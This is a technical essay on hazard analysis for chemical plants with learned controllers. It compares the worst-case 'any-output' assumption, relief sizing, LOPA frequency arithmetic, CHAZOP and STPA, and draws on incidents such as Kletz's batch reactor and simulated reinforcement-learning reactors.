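If a is between 0 and 1 and x starts at zero, x cannot exceed m/(1 − a). With a = 0.9 and m = 1, the bound is 10. If anything above 8 is dangerous, the designer can reduce m to 0.8, which keeps x within 8 whatever the controller does. Kafash and colleagues do the same for several inputs together and look for the limits that restrict the plant least. In their two-input example, the largest permitted value falls by about 3% for one input and 28% for the other.

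If a is 1.1 instead, x can grow without limit however small m is. Kafash and colleagues note that the reachable set is unbounded for any process that is unstable without control. HSE warns that exothermic reactions tend to be unstable, so clamps alone cannot make such a reactor safe against every output. The separator corresponds to a = 1, because its level adds up the difference between inflow and outflow. A clamp on the outlet valve slows the draining without stopping it, so the relief valve still has to be large enough for the gas that follows the liquid out.

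Tight limits also interfere with ordinary control. Escudero, Murguia and colleagues (2021), in *Enforcing Safety under Actuator Attacks through Input Filtering*, regard this as the main drawback of fixed limits and instead put a filter between the controller and the actuators. In the one-variable process, a single push of 1 does little harm, while the same push held for a long time takes x to 10, and a filter can treat the two differently. Their method looks for a filter that keeps the plant's long-run behaviour inside the safe region for every controller output, while changing the signals as little as possible. They tested it only in simulation, and it too requires a process that settles without control. Both methods assume a linear process, which poorly describes a distillation column during a change of crude oil.

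### Practices that fit the assumption

Relief valve design comes closest to the any-output assumption in everyday work. *Avoid Pressure Relief System Pitfalls*, a guide to common mistakes published by the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), warns that a control valve "may fail in any position", whatever position the drawing gives. AIChE's *Can a Fail-Open Valve Fail Closed?* describes a chilled-water valve that should have failed open but stayed closed because the linkage between its actuator and its positioner had broken. The valve kept signalling that it was open.

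Designers therefore assume the worst position and calculate the resulting flow. In an example from Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Overpressure Protection Evaluation Guide* (2025), a regulator feeds gas from a cylinder at 2,265 pounds per square inch into a system designed for 50. The guide assumes that the regulator fails fully open, whatever the cause, and concludes that the system needs a relief device.

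For gas blowing through from a separator, AIChE recommends a staged calculation. The designer first checks whether the liquid in the upstream vessel would overfill the downstream one. If so, the relief valve must handle the liquid overflow, then the liquid that the incoming gas pushes out, and finally the gas itself. Many designers also assume that the control valve and its bypass are both fully open. This assumption goes beyond what the controller could do alone, since operators usually open the bypass by hand.

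Designers also do not rely on the control system for help. *When a Control Valve Phase Change Results in Unfavorable Control Response* (2023) summarises the rule in Standard 521 of the American Petroleum Institute (API), the main American standard on relief loads. Under this rule, designers take no credit for a favourable response from the basic controls and assume an unfavourable one. If a separator loses its feed, its level valve would normally close as the level fell, but the designer assumes that the valve stays where it is. If the level controller works by setting the target of a flow controller, however, the valve may open further, and the relief valve has to be larger.

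So the API rule still requires someone to predict which way the controller will move the valve. According to the abstract, this usually takes little effort, which is true of a PID loop. If the controller were a neural network that reads measurements from all over the unit, a designer who could not predict its response would have to assume a fully open valve. This is the any-output assumption, and it could require a larger relief valve than the plant has.

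Keeping the safety instrumented system separate reflects the same distrust of the controller. HSE tells analysts to treat control system failure as part of how a hazard starts, and not to count the control system as reducing the risk. The learned-control projects in Japan likewise kept their interlocks independent of the AI.

Engineers who build autonomous machines have their own version, called the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: an untrusted high-performance controller, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches to the safe one when the system approaches danger. According to *ADMITBench* (2026), a benchmark for advice that language models give to industrial plants, a variant called Black-Box Simplex works for controllers whose internals are unavailable. The monitor's switching rule still has to suit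 the particular system. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends such run-time protection as a complement to testing and verification, especially where the learned part can't be completely verified. The any-output assumption goes further, because it would let the team skip the testing.

### The search for a written rule

No process-industry standard, company guide or control project seems to state outright that a HAZOP should assume any output the actuators allow. That assumption is an inference from the practices above, and engineers who follow them might not accept it in its general form.

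The nearest written rule comes from nuclear power. Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission use the *Standard Review Plan* to review reactor designs, and a 2015 draft chapter covers control systems that have no safety function. Reviewers should confirm that the effects of operating these systems, or of their failure, are "bounded by the accident analyses". They should also confirm that those analyses do not depend on any control function working, and that they consider both what the control system might do and what it might fail to do. Reviewers do not need to trust the controls if the accident analysis is severe enough to cover anything the controls can cause.

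However, in the same chapter the NRC also asks for a structured software development process and an account of failure modes such as software design errors. It excludes multiple independent failures. The NRC therefore uses bounding analysis in addition to a review of the controller.

HSE gives similar guidance for chemical plants. It asks designers to consider the control system's failure modes, calls the use of a "learning system for direct process control" novel, and asks for an adequate assessment of the risks. Most of the guidance's references date from the 1980s and 1990s, and several plants now run such systems, but the guidance does not suggest that strong safeguards make the assessment unnecessary.

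### One valve at a time

The formal argument covers all the outputs together, in any sequence, within their limits. Teams usually make a much weaker assumption, that one output goes to its extreme while everything else behaves normally. Fluid Handling Pro's *Modern Design Considerations for Pressure Relief Systems*, summarising changes to API 521, describes the relief case as one inlet control valve fully open, regardless of its failure position.

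The gap matters when two valves affect the same hazard. Cheresources' *An Introduction To The Concept Of Double Jeopardy In Process Safety* considers whether, when a distillation column's condenser loses its cooling water, the steam valve on the reboiler (which boils the liquid at the bottom) could fail open at the same moment. The article treats the two events as unrelated and sizes the relief valve for the normal flow of vapour only.

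Suppose the column normally produces 60 tonnes of vapour an hour, its condenser can handle 70, and a fully open steam valve would raise the vapour flow to 90.

| Case | Vapour to relieve (tonnes an hour) |
|---|---|
| Cooling lost, steam normal | 60 |
| Steam valve fully open, cooling working | 20 |
| Cooling lost and steam valve fully open | 90 |

A relief valve sized for 60 tonnes is large enough when the steam and cooling water faults are checked one at a time, but it is a third too small for both together. That combination may be rare enough to ignore if separate equipment controls the steam and the cooling water, but a single bad calculation could produce it if one learned controller sets both valves.

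The one-at-a-time check establishes the premise for only a small part of 𝒰, so the conclusion follows only for controllers whose outputs stay in that part. The outputs of a controller that moves 13 valves together fall outside it. To extend the result, a team would have to show that the worst consequence occurs with one valve at its extreme and the rest normal, and whether it does depends on the process. The team would also have to consider the order and timing of the moves, because 𝒰 includes outputs that swing back and forth as well as outputs that stay high.

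API 521 closes part of the gap. Under the 2007 edition, as quoted by a reader of the Cheresources article, it is not double jeopardy to assume that helpful instrument responses are absent when an unrelated event causes the overpressure. A designer must therefore allow for a steam valve that fails to close when the cooling stops. A steam valve that opens at that moment is worse. The article excludes this case as an unrelated failure, but the two events are related if the controller opens the valve because it has misread the loss of cooling.

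In the study behind NRC's *Item A-47*, which ended in 1989, regulatory staff examined failures of ordinary control systems, "either singly or in selected combinations", that might overfill, overheat, overcool or overpressurise a reactor. They found that most plants already had substantial protection, but recommended systems to prevent overfilling at plants that needed them. So even in an industry that relies on bounding analysis, the staff found some control failures that existing protection did not cover. Digital equipment adds to the work, since guidance from the US industry's Nuclear Energy Institute, NEI (2020), says that reviews of digital changes should consider what happens when one device takes over functions that several had performed.

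### Limits, separation and demand

Even the strong version holds only if the limits in the analysis are real. A clamp inside the learned controller's own software does not count, so without another clamp the team should define 𝒰 by the valve's full travel. The analysis can use a BPCS clamp on the valve signal, and the size of the valve body is an even firmer limit. However, AIChE notes that engineers sometimes mistake one valve type for another on a drawing and underestimate the flow.

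The safeguards must also share nothing with the controller that could disable both. In *Key Issues After 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) say that analysts may count two loops in one control system as protection only if the loops have separate sensors, input cards, processors, output cards and valves. A learned controller that runs in the same processor as a backup loop would fail this test. Bridges and Dowell, who were among the originators of LOPA, say that analysts still break the independence rule occasionally, usually without meaning to.

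A relief valve large enough for every possible output still gives no protection if the isolating valve beside it is closed. Bridges and colleagues report that several companies found these isolating valves wrongly closed about 1% to 4% of the time, despite tags marking them as locked open. The committee that wrote the industry's guidebook on protection layers therefore assigned relief valves with isolating valves a failure probability of one in ten until a site could show that it did better.

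The safeguards may also be smaller than people think. In *Pressure-Relief System Design*, Prophet and Houston describe a review of every relief system in one petrochemical unit. About 70% had a problem, although many were easy to fix, and inadequate capacity was the most common reason for judging a system deficient. Control valve failures accounted for very few of the undersized systems, which is good evidence for the one-at-a-time practice. More were undersized because the original designers had not considered a manual bypass. The study covers only that unit and does not report any check of several control valves opening together.

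The formal argument also leaves out frequency. It shows that the consequence is tolerable when the safeguards work, but a trip sometimes fails, and the more often it is needed, the sooner it will be needed when it has failed. HSE therefore expects designers to ensure that control failures do not place more demands on the protective system than it was designed for.

Suppose a LOPA assumes that the separator's level loop fails once in ten years and that the low-level trip fails one time in 100. The expected accident frequency is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year. Now suppose a learned controller drives the level down to the trip ten times a year. Simple multiplication gives 0.1 accidents a year, but Bridges and colleagues explain that this is too high. When demands come more than twice as often as tests, almost any failure of the trip will soon meet a demand, so the trip's own failure rate sets the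 accident frequency. For a failure probability P and a test interval T of one year,

failure rate = 2P/T = 2 × 0.01/1 = 0.02 a year

That is one accident in 50 years instead of one in 1,000, even though the valve, trip and worst case are the same. To know whether the trip is good enough, somebody has to estimate how often the controller will make the trip necessary, and the any-output assumption doesn't help with that estimate.

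### The complaint that worst cases are too pessimistic

Bridges and colleagues make the opposite objection to assuming the worst. They say that analysts often assign the worst-case consequence to a control system failure, which "sounds wise" but can greatly overstate the risk. In one of their examples, analysts assume that a steel pipe that becomes colder than its design temperature will turn brittle and break right across, when this may happen in only one case in 50 or 100.

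Bridges and colleagues make the same point about overpressure. Manufacturers test vessels with water at 130% or 150% of the relief valve's set point, and Bridges and colleagues expect large leaks only above 200% of the maximum allowable working pressure and a rupture only at 300% or 400%. Some teams nevertheless assume a catastrophic failure as soon as the pressure passes the set point. Bridges and colleagues report that, in their consulting experience, industry tends to overestimate risk and buy safety systems it does not need.

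This is a fair criticism of how teams fill in the consequence column, but the any-output assumption is about how far a controller can push the process, not what steel does after the process has gone wrong. A team can accept every possible valve position as a cause and still calculate the consequences carefully. Prophet and Houston note that dynamic simulation, which follows pressures and flows over time, typically gives smaller relief loads than the traditional methods. In some cases, pessimism about consequences makes no difference. The Los Alamos cylinder could expose its system to 45 times the design pressure, far beyond any margin established by testing.

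Where the margin does matter, the discount depends on how often the excursion occurs. If a pipe breaks in one cold excursion out of 100 and a controller causes ten such excursions a year, the pipe breaks about once in ten years. Bridges and colleagues want operators to record every excursion, including the harmless ones, so that analysts can replace the worst-case assumption with evidence. A newly trained controller has no such record. Bridges and colleagues also mention companies that multiply the accident frequency by a probability of leak or rupture, but in the same paper they advise analysts to leave such factors out of LOPA because people misuse them.

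Bridges and colleagues give their own counterexample, the 2005 fire at the Buncefield fuel depot in England. A petrol tank overflowed, and the resulting explosions and fire engulfed 20 large tanks and cost about £1 billion. They think most analysts would have predicted a pool of burning petrol around the tank and dismissed as excessive the safeguards that now seem necessary.

The complaint is stronger against the strong version of the assumption than against the one-at-a-time check. In the column example, protecting against every combination requires relief capacity for 90 tonnes an hour instead of 60, and a larger flare system to burn what comes out. If the controller would never open the steam valve while the cooling was off, the money spent on that extra capacity would be wasted. To avoid this expense, a company needs evidence that the controller will never do so, which it can get only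 by studying the controller.

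## The case for examining the control logic itself

One reason to study a controller is to save money on relief capacity. Engineers who worked on early computer-controlled plants had another reason: software can do exactly what its developers intended and still cause an accident. A list of controller failures omits such accidents because nothing in the controller has failed. Trevor Kletz, who edited ICI's safety newsletter, made this point with incidents from chemical plants. The same concern motivated CHAZOP, a HAZOP-style study of the control system itself, and system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method from Nancy Leveson of MIT.

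### Kletz's batch reactor

Kletz's best-known example happened at a batch reactor in England. In a batch process the valves follow a sequence, so there is no single steady state to hold. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of cooling water to a condenser, which removed the heat of the reaction. Brazendale and Lloyd retell the incident from Kletz's 1983 account in *The design and validation of software used in control systems*. The programmers had been told that if any alarm occurred on the plant, the computer should leave all the control variables as they were and sound an alarm.

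On one occasion, the computer received a low-oil signal from a gearbox just after a charge of reactant had gone into the reactor. Leveson and Stephanopoulos (2014), in *A system-theoretic, control-inspired view and approach to process safety*, describe the charge as catalyst and add that the computer had only just begun to increase the cooling water. The computer sounded the alarm and held every output where it was, so the cooling water flow stayed low. The operators were busy with the gearbox and did not notice that the reactor was overheating. The relief valve lifted and discharged the reactor's contents into the atmosphere.

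A HAZOP team had studied this reactor at the design stage. Kletz found that the people involved did not understand what went on inside the computer, and that the programmers were unsure what "keeping the control variables as they were" meant. The phrase has at least two readings. If the computer holds the valves still, the cooling flow stays low. If it holds the temperature steady, it has to keep adjusting the cooling valve, and the reactor probably stays cool. Any chemical engineer on the team could have told the programmers which reading was safe, but the team did not know the phrase was ambiguous.

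Leveson and Stephanopoulos count no component failures in this accident, which is fair if we exclude whatever lowered the oil. They distinguish reliability, the probability that a component does what its specification requires, from safety, which depends on how the components act together. The reactor's computer was perfectly reliable in this sense. For the same reason, they object to fault trees (diagrams that trace an accident back to its causes) with a box labeled "Software Fails", which they call useless and misleading. Their objection applies equally to a HAZOP worksheet with the entry "AI controller fails".

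Leveson attributes most software-related losses to errors in the requirements in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (April 2026). Either the developers had wrong or incomplete assumptions about the process and what the software should do, or they did not provide for a state the process could reach. The reactor fits the second case because nobody had provided for an alarm in the minutes after charging. Feltoe's premise that the design is correct would leave both kinds of error out of the HAZOP.

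### What a "frozen" row would have caught

In a continuous plant, a frozen valve usually does no harm until something else changes. In this reactor the change was part of the recipe, because every batch needed more cooling once the charge was in. A team that worked through the batch step by step and wrote "cooling water loop frozen" at this step would have seen immediately that the reactor would overheat. A row for "cooling water valve fails closed" would have shown the same result. A team using the short list could therefore have identified the physical consequence.

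A remedy was also available. If the team had responded to either row by asking for a high-temperature trip, with its own sensor and an independent way of stopping the reaction, the trip might have prevented the discharge whatever the computer did. The incident therefore supports the any-output assumption. It also shows how much the choice of safeguard matters, because the relief valve opened as it should and presumably saved the vessel, but only by releasing the contents.

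The rows would have been much less help in estimating frequency. Suppose the plant ran 500 batches a year and the cooling had to increase during ten minutes of each. Those minutes add up to 83 hours, or just under 1% of the year. If the plant had 50 alarms a year at random times, one would fall within the critical ten minutes about every two years. An analyst who thought of a frozen loop as a hardware fault might have assumed one in ten years, and underestimated the frequency by a factor of about five. The analyst could not have corrected the figure from the worksheet, because the team did not know that a gearbox alarm could freeze the cooling.

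The row would probably also have listed "operator responds to high temperature" as a safeguard, but in the accident the same event froze the cooling and drew the operators away. The row would have described one stuck loop, whereas the program held every output on the plant. A team that expected a stuck valve would have looked for a better valve or more frequent maintenance, and neither would have helped. The programmers could have removed the fault by changing one instruction so that a gearbox alarm left the temperature control running.

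### CHAZOP: guidewords for the computer

*Computer Control and Human Error* (Kletz, 1995) identifies treating the computer as a "black box" as one source of incidents at computer-controlled plants. The book reviews the versions of CHAZOP that engineers and researchers had proposed by then and adds one based on analysis of past incidents.

A CHAZOP team examines the control system the way a HAZOP team examines pipes and vessels. It checks the hardware by asking which loops share an input card or a power supply, and what each output does when that card, the supply or a network link fails. It also checks the logic, for example by asking what the program does when a signal is missing, late or out of range, or when an operator gives a command at the wrong moment. For Kletz's reactor, the team would have asked what the computer would do on receiving the gearbox alarm at each stage of the batch.

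An HSE checklist that Brazendale and Lloyd reproduce gives a good idea of the questions, although HSE wrote it for people who specify software and not for CHAZOP teams. It asks whether the specification states clearly:

- what the software should do when an input is out of range
- how it should respond to each operator command, including illegal or unexpected ones
- what information it should give the operator at any time
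- how the requirements differ between start-up, normal operation and shutdown
- what should happen when the power fails and when it returns

The question about start-up, normal operation and shutdown comes closest to the reactor's problem. If someone had extended it to the stages of a batch, the rule "hold everything on any alarm" would have been hard to defend. HSE's guidance contained 16 checklists with more than 100 questions relevant to software, so Kletz's objection to long checklists applies to it.

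For a learned controller, the hardware questions apply almost unchanged. A team can ask what the valves do when the link to a separate AI station breaks, and whether the clamps in the BPCS still work then. The logic questions still make sense, but the team needs test runs to answer them. To find out how the controller responds when a level reading goes out of range, for example, an engineer has to repeat the test with different values for the other measurements.

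The specification of a learned controller is also harder to find. Brazendale and Lloyd distinguish verification, "Have we built the product right?", from validation, "Have we built the right product?" The reactor's software would have passed verification, because it did what the instruction required. A controller trained by reinforcement learning has a reward function instead of the written list of requirements that a conventional program has. A high score shows that the training worked, but the reward function may still omit something the plant needs, such as extra cooling when an alarm arrives at an awkward time.

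### Four ways to misuse one valve

CHAZOP keeps the form of a HAZOP, while STPA starts from a different diagram. HAZOP teams often work from a piping and instrumentation diagram, which emphasises physical flows, as Thomas notes in *A Systems Approach to Safety using STAMP/STPA* (2020). It shows the cooling valve and its pipe, but not the rule the computer uses to move the valve. An STPA analyst instead draws the control structure, with a box for each controller, human or automatic, and arrows for the commands it gives and the feedback it receives. According to Leveson's *STPA Handbook*, the method assumes that accidents can come from component failures and also from unsafe interactions between components, even when none of them has failed.

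In the four steps of the analysis, the analyst identifies the losses and hazards to prevent, draws the control structure, works out which control actions would be unsafe, and looks for scenarios in which they could occur. John Thomas of MIT teaches the third step with a simplified reactor much like Kletz's, in which the computer opens and closes a catalyst valve and a cooling water valve. His *STAMP/STPA Intermediate Tutorial* lists four ways a command can be unsafe, which the table applies to the water valve. The first three safety constraints in the table come from the tutorial, and the fourth follows the same pattern.

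| Kind of unsafe control action | Example for the water valve | Safety constraint |
|---|---|---|
| The controller does not give the command | Computer does not open the water valve when the catalyst valve is open | Must open the water valve whenever the catalyst valve is open |
| The controller gives the command when it does harm | Computer closes the water valve while the catalyst valve is open | Must not close the water valve while the catalyst valve is open |
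| The command comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | Computer opens the water valve more than X seconds after the catalyst valve | Must open the water valve within X seconds of the catalyst valve |
| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | Computer stops opening the water valve too soon while the catalyst valve is open | Must go on opening the water valve until the flow is sufficient |

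Each entry names the controller, the command, whether the controller gives or withholds it, and the context that makes this dangerous. Context is the main thing missing from "fails closed". Closing the water valve is normal at the end of a batch but dangerous in the middle, and the entry for a broken valve does not distinguish the two cases.

An analyst can write these constraints without knowing anything about the program. Kletz's HAZOP team could not have predicted what the computer would do, but before anyone wrote the code, an analyst could have compared the first constraint with the instruction to hold everything on any alarm and seen that they conflicted.

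However, the constraint works only if it is written for the right context. In the accident the catalyst had already gone in, so the catalyst valve may well have been shut again when the alarm came. In that case the computer would have satisfied every line of the table while the reactor overheated. The relevant context was unreacted material in the vessel, whether or not the valve was open. Thomas's tutorial teaches the method on a deliberately simple plant, so this is no great criticism of it, but STPA, like HAZOP, depends on people who know the chemistry.

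The four kinds also fit commands such as "open" and "close" better than a continuous signal. For the separator's outlet valve, "65% open" is unsafe if that is too far open for the present level and inflow, and the analyst has to specify the limit. If one controller sets 13 valves, the context for each includes the other 12.

In the last step, the analyst asks how each unsafe action could arise. Thomas lists a flawed control algorithm, a wrong internal model of the process, missing or delayed feedback, conflicting commands from another controller, and failed sensors and actuators. He also asks how a correct command could fail to take effect. *Hazard Analysis with STPA Methods*, which applies STPA to the level of molten metal in a casting mould, describes how a slightly slow actuator and a slightly drifting sensor, each harmless alone, can together make the controller's action unsafe. An analyst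 filling in a worksheet one cause at a time would probably miss this combination.

Engineers can test a neural network against these constraints too, using a simulator. They can also program a constraint into the BPCS, so that the water valve opens within X seconds of the catalyst valve whatever the network's output is. The ENEOS system similarly had separate logic that could overwrite the AI's output. Enforcing a constraint this way reduces the set of outputs that can reach the plant, so it also helps a team that prefers to assume the network could produce any output within the limits.

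### What went wrong in recorded incidents

HSE's *Out of control* (2003) analyses 34 incidents, which are better evidence than a single accident of how often control logic is to blame. The analysis dates from the first edition in 1995, and HSE kept it unchanged in the second because it considered the findings still valid. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* gives the primary causes of the incidents as percentages, from which the approximate number for each cause can be calculated.

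| Primary cause | Share | Approximate number of incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

People who want to examine control logic often cite the 44%, which suggests that a review will miss a great deal if it assumes the specification is correct. But the figure comes from only 34 incidents, so each one accounts for about three percentage points, and HSE chose them for the lessons they offered.

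"Specification" also seems to cover two different things. *Computers in chemical plant*, Jones's HSE paper on an early group of the same reports, lists them separately. Just over 10% of the causes were poor specification of what the system should do, typically because nobody had recognised a hazard. More than 30% were poor "safety integrity", which Jones explains as a lack of back-up or safety devices. These add up to a little over 40%, so the later figure of 44% is probably their sum. If so, in most of the specification incidents nobody had asked for adequate protection, which supports strong independent safeguards at least as much as it supports studying the software.

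The seven incidents that followed changes after commissioning are harder to reconcile with the any-output view, which implies that a new control model needs no new hazard study. Retraining a controller, as at Yokkaichi, is such a change. Jones was already uneasy about the prospect of "neural computers" in control when HSE inspectors were still finding basic mistakes with the first generation of plant computers.

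The French Ministry of Ecology's *Accident analysis of industrial automation* covers 325 accidents recorded in ARIA, the French database of industrial accidents, up to the end of 2012. Of these, 275 involved a failure in what the ministry calls the processing function, which includes controllers, programs, screens and the operators who supervise the plant from a control room. The other 50 happened or got worse because the plant had too little automation.

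Errors by the people monitoring the process directly caused 173 of the 275 accidents (63%), and hardware or software component failures directly caused the other 102. In more than half of these component failures, the system malfunctioned without failing completely. The ministry links these malfunctions to programming and warns that operators find them hard to detect. An entry such as "BPCS failure" poorly describes a control system that is still running but working incorrectly.

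In one such accident, as in Kletz's reactor, a minor fault stopped the automation from acting while the process carried on. At a biogas plant in 2010, a bad connection on a single valve disabled the automatic sequence, which could then neither transfer the gas nor send it to the flare. Gas production continued, the pressure in the gas holder rose until its safety valve opened, and about 600 kg of biogas escaped in 20 minutes. Nobody could work the valves from the control room, so an operator had to go out and do it by hand.

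The ministry found 314 root causes in the 275 accidents. It attributed 45% to specification and design, including programming and screen layout, and 46% to operation, including training and maintenance. These shares are not directly comparable with HSE's, because HSE assigned one primary cause to each incident and the ministry allowed several. In both reviews, however, a large share of the causes were decisions people made before the plant started up.

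More than half of the French accidents happened outside normal operation, for example during maintenance or restarts. This matters for HAZOP because the method was originally developed for steady-state operation.

Hardware such as processors and electronic cards played a part in 49% of the accidents in the French figures, so a team still needs the rows for a dead or stuck output, even though Leveson considers computer hardware failures rare today. They may be rare relative to the number of computers in use. The ministry acknowledges that ARIA records accidents and not the reliability of equipment, that some industries report more than others, and that the summaries do not always give the technical cause. A plant cannot use either review to estimate how often its own control logic will cause trouble, because neither includes the systems that ran without an accident.

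### The fertiliser plant comparison

Incident reviews show what went wrong, but not whether a different method would have found the problem beforehand. Jamal and colleagues tried to answer that question in 2022 by comparing HAZOP and STPA on a real fertiliser plant. Leveson calls their study the most scientific and useful comparison of the two methods so far. The details below come from her 2026 account.

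The system removes carbon dioxide from process gas, and has both automatic and human controls. A multidisciplinary team, led by people with decades of experience, carried out a HAZOP before the plant started up. The team added a LOPA-style analysis, and independent reviewers checked the results for gaps. The study covered the control system, and most of its 436 actions concerned interlocks, alarms, control actions, procedures and deviations such as "no flow".

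The plant had a hydrogen fire after start-up. Its gas purification included a methanator, a reactor that converts leftover carbon oxides into methane. When the methanator tripped, a valve supplying seal gas (gas that keeps process fluid from leaking out around a machine's shaft) should have closed, but the designers had not included that requirement and the HAZOP team had not noticed the omission. The valve stayed open because it never received a command to close, which is not a failure that "fails open" describes.

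A separate team, also with more than ten years' experience of its method, then applied STPA to the same system. The team knew nothing about the fire or the subsequent repairs. It worked only from material from before the plant started up, though it could ask specific questions that arose from the analysis. It was less than half the size of the HAZOP team, spent less than half the time and knew the plant less well. Both teams found physical problems such as a blocked or failed valve, but only the STPA team anticipated the causes of the accident and the corrective actions the company later took.

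Jamal and colleagues concluded that the HAZOP had not adequately considered several kinds of problem, including missing or unsafe logic, missing feedback, and interactions between controllers. One example is a condition that triggers an automatic trip downstream and also leads an operator to open a valve by hand. Another is a trip that works in all but one case, an exception that operators do not expect.

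This is good evidence that an expert, well-reviewed HAZOP can miss a serious gap in control logic, but much weaker evidence that STPA is better in general. The comparison covers only one plant, which was of interest because it had suffered an accident that its HAZOP had not identified. Even if the STPA team had also missed the valve, the two methods would only have tied on that accident, so HAZOP could not have come out ahead on it. A fairer test would include plants with no known flaws and count what each method missed.

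Leveson also doesn't say how many recommendations the STPA team made, though she reports 436 actions from the HAZOP. That missing number matters because a team that makes enough recommendations is likely to include the right one. She has an interest in the result because she originated STPA, and Thomas, who wrote the handbook with her, appears to have co-written the study.

Leveson calls HAZOP a very powerful method and says that scientific comparisons in the process industry are only beginning. She asks for more of them, including comparisons of cost, and complains that most published ones match HAZOP experts against beginners in STPA and use very simple examples. Thomas lists further successes for STPA, including a blind study by EPRI, the American electric power research institute, in which only the STPA analysts found the scenario of a real accident. The earlier analyses in that case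 were a fault tree and a study of component failures, so the study provides little evidence about HAZOP.

### The reply that a good HAZOP asks the same questions

Defenders of HAZOP can answer that it already covers these questions. Applying the guideword "No" to the command "open water valve" gives the first kind of unsafe control action in STPA, and "Reverse" or "Other than" gives the second. The HAZOP standard, IEC 61882, also has the guidewords "Early", "Late", "Before" and "After" for timing and sequence, which cover the third. "More" and "Less" cover a command that lasts too long or stops too soon. The spillway worksheet applied guidewords to commands in this way, and the causes it listed included logic errors. On this view, Kletz's team needed a control engineer in the room, as Primatech recommends, and a node for each step of the batch.

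Kletz would have agreed with much of this, since he proposed extending HAZOP to deal with computers. Leveson would disagree, because she says that attempts to extend the traditional methods to software have never succeeded in practice, but she names no attempts and gives no evidence. The fertiliser comparison doesn't settle the matter either, because she describes the study as a HAZOP that followed standard industry practice and doesn't mention a separate CHAZOP. A CHAZOP team that asked what every valve should do when the methanator trips might well have found the missing requirement.

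Still, if the team should have caught a missed logic error by asking about commands and examining the program, as the defence holds, then it should not have treated the controller as a box that fails high, low or frozen. The fertiliser team had experience, time and independent reviewers, so its omission is hard to blame on a badly run study. A more likely reason is that teams apply the guidewords to whatever is in front of them. A team with a drawing of pipes and valves will ask about flow in the pipes, but it will ask about commands only if somebody decides to include them.

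Examining the logic of every loop would take considerable time, and Feltoe's exhausted teams would gain little from analysing hundreds of PID loops whose behaviour any control engineer can predict. Kletz's reactor, the biogas plant and the fertiliser plant all went wrong where an alarm, a fault or a trip in one place should have made the control system act somewhere else. Such links are most common in batch sequences, trip logic and controllers that set several outputs together, so a team could reserve CHAZOP or STPA for these.

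## What is known about how learned controllers go wrong

Whether a learned controller needs its own CHAZOP or STPA depends partly on how it goes wrong. Six patterns matter for a hazard study: plausible but wrong outputs in conditions outside the training data, a lasting offset from the set point, control that gradually worsens as the plant changes, overreaction to small sensor errors, rapid switching between limits, and outputs that suit the simulator better than the plant. Most of the evidence comes from simulations. Tests on real equipment have mainly involved fusion experiments and hydraulic machinery, and chemical plant operators have published almost nothing about faults in their learned controllers.

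### Two simulated reactors

The most relevant tests use a continuous stirred-tank reactor, a vessel with a steady flow in and out. *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* (Bloor, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) simulates one that turns a substance A into a product B, some of which then reacts to form C. The controller reads the concentration of B, the temperature and the volume, all with measurement noise. It sets the temperature of the cooling jacket between 290 and 450 K and the inlet flow between 99 and 105 cubic metres a minute.

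They compared three controllers on this reactor. The first is a plain neural network that sets both outputs directly. The second is a hybrid, in which a smaller network adjusts the constants of two PID loops and the loops set the outputs. The third is a pair of PID loops with fixed constants.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control*, Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani (2025) used a simpler reactor model with one input and one output. They trained four well-known reinforcement learning algorithms (DDPG, TD3, PPO and TD-MPC2) for 200,000 steps each and compared them with a linear quadratic integral (LQI) controller, a conventional design that calculates its response from a linear model of the process and includes an integral term. All five controllers had the same objective.

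Neither comparison is neutral. Bloor and colleagues wrote their paper to present the hybrid and included the plain network as a baseline for it to outperform. In the other study, LQI had an exact model of the reactor, which no plant engineer has. Both reactors are also much simpler than the distillation columns at Yokkaichi and Kawasaki.

### Outside the training data

Training fits a network's outputs to the situations in its data. In other situations the network still produces an output, but one that was never checked during training. The output stays within the usual limits, so the valve position may look normal.

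Bloor and colleagues trained their controllers on nine set points for the concentration of B, between 0.1 and 0.8 mol/m³. The test started at 0.075, just below that range, and then moved to 0.45 and 0.75. Each controller's score was the negative sum of its squared errors and a penalty for control effort, so a perfect score would be zero. The hybrid scored −1.33, the fixed PID loops −1.77 and the plain network −2.08.

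They attribute the network's low test score to poor tracking at the unfamiliar set point. In training, this network had done about as well as the hybrid, so its training score did not indicate the problem. The test score combines errors with control effort, so it doesn't show how far the concentration was from its target.

Conventional loops also fail outside the range they were tuned for. In a second test, the set point rose to 0.88. Above a jacket temperature of about 390 K, the second reaction consumes B so fast that more heat no longer raises the concentration of B. The fixed PID loops became unstable there and scored −6.81. The hybrid also became unstable and scored −4.04, but after more training that included this region, it stayed stable and scored −2.07. Bloor and colleagues give no result for the plain network in this test.

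An engineer can write down the range for which a PID loop's constants are suitable, but separate ranges are not enough for a network with many inputs, because each reading can be within its normal range while the combination is new. If each of ten readings can be low, medium or high within its normal range, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, and a year of plant data may contain only a small fraction of them. This is why the developers of the ENEOS system wanted a signal when the plant moved outside the conditions the system was trained on.

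### Lasting offset

Suppose that a process in steady state follows y = G·u + d, where y is the measured variable, u the valve opening, G the strength of the valve's effect and d a disturbance that nobody measures. A network trained with d = 0 could learn the right opening for each set point r, plus a correction K for each unit of error:

u = r/G + K · (r − y)

Substituting this into the first equation gives

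y − r = d / (1 + G·K)

If G·K is 4, a disturbance of 5 units leaves y 1 unit away from its set point for as long as the disturbance lasts. A PID loop would remove this error, because its integral term keeps moving the valve until the error is zero.

The steady-state error comes from the missing integral term, not from the learning. *Physical AI* (2026) describes a robot whose controller responds only to the present error in its speed. On a slope, the robot settles below its target speed because the controller needs a continuing error to produce the extra force. A learned controller can have integral action too. Agyei and colleagues included the accumulated error in the objective, and all four learned controllers ended with a steady-state error of 0.00 on the reactor, as LQI did.

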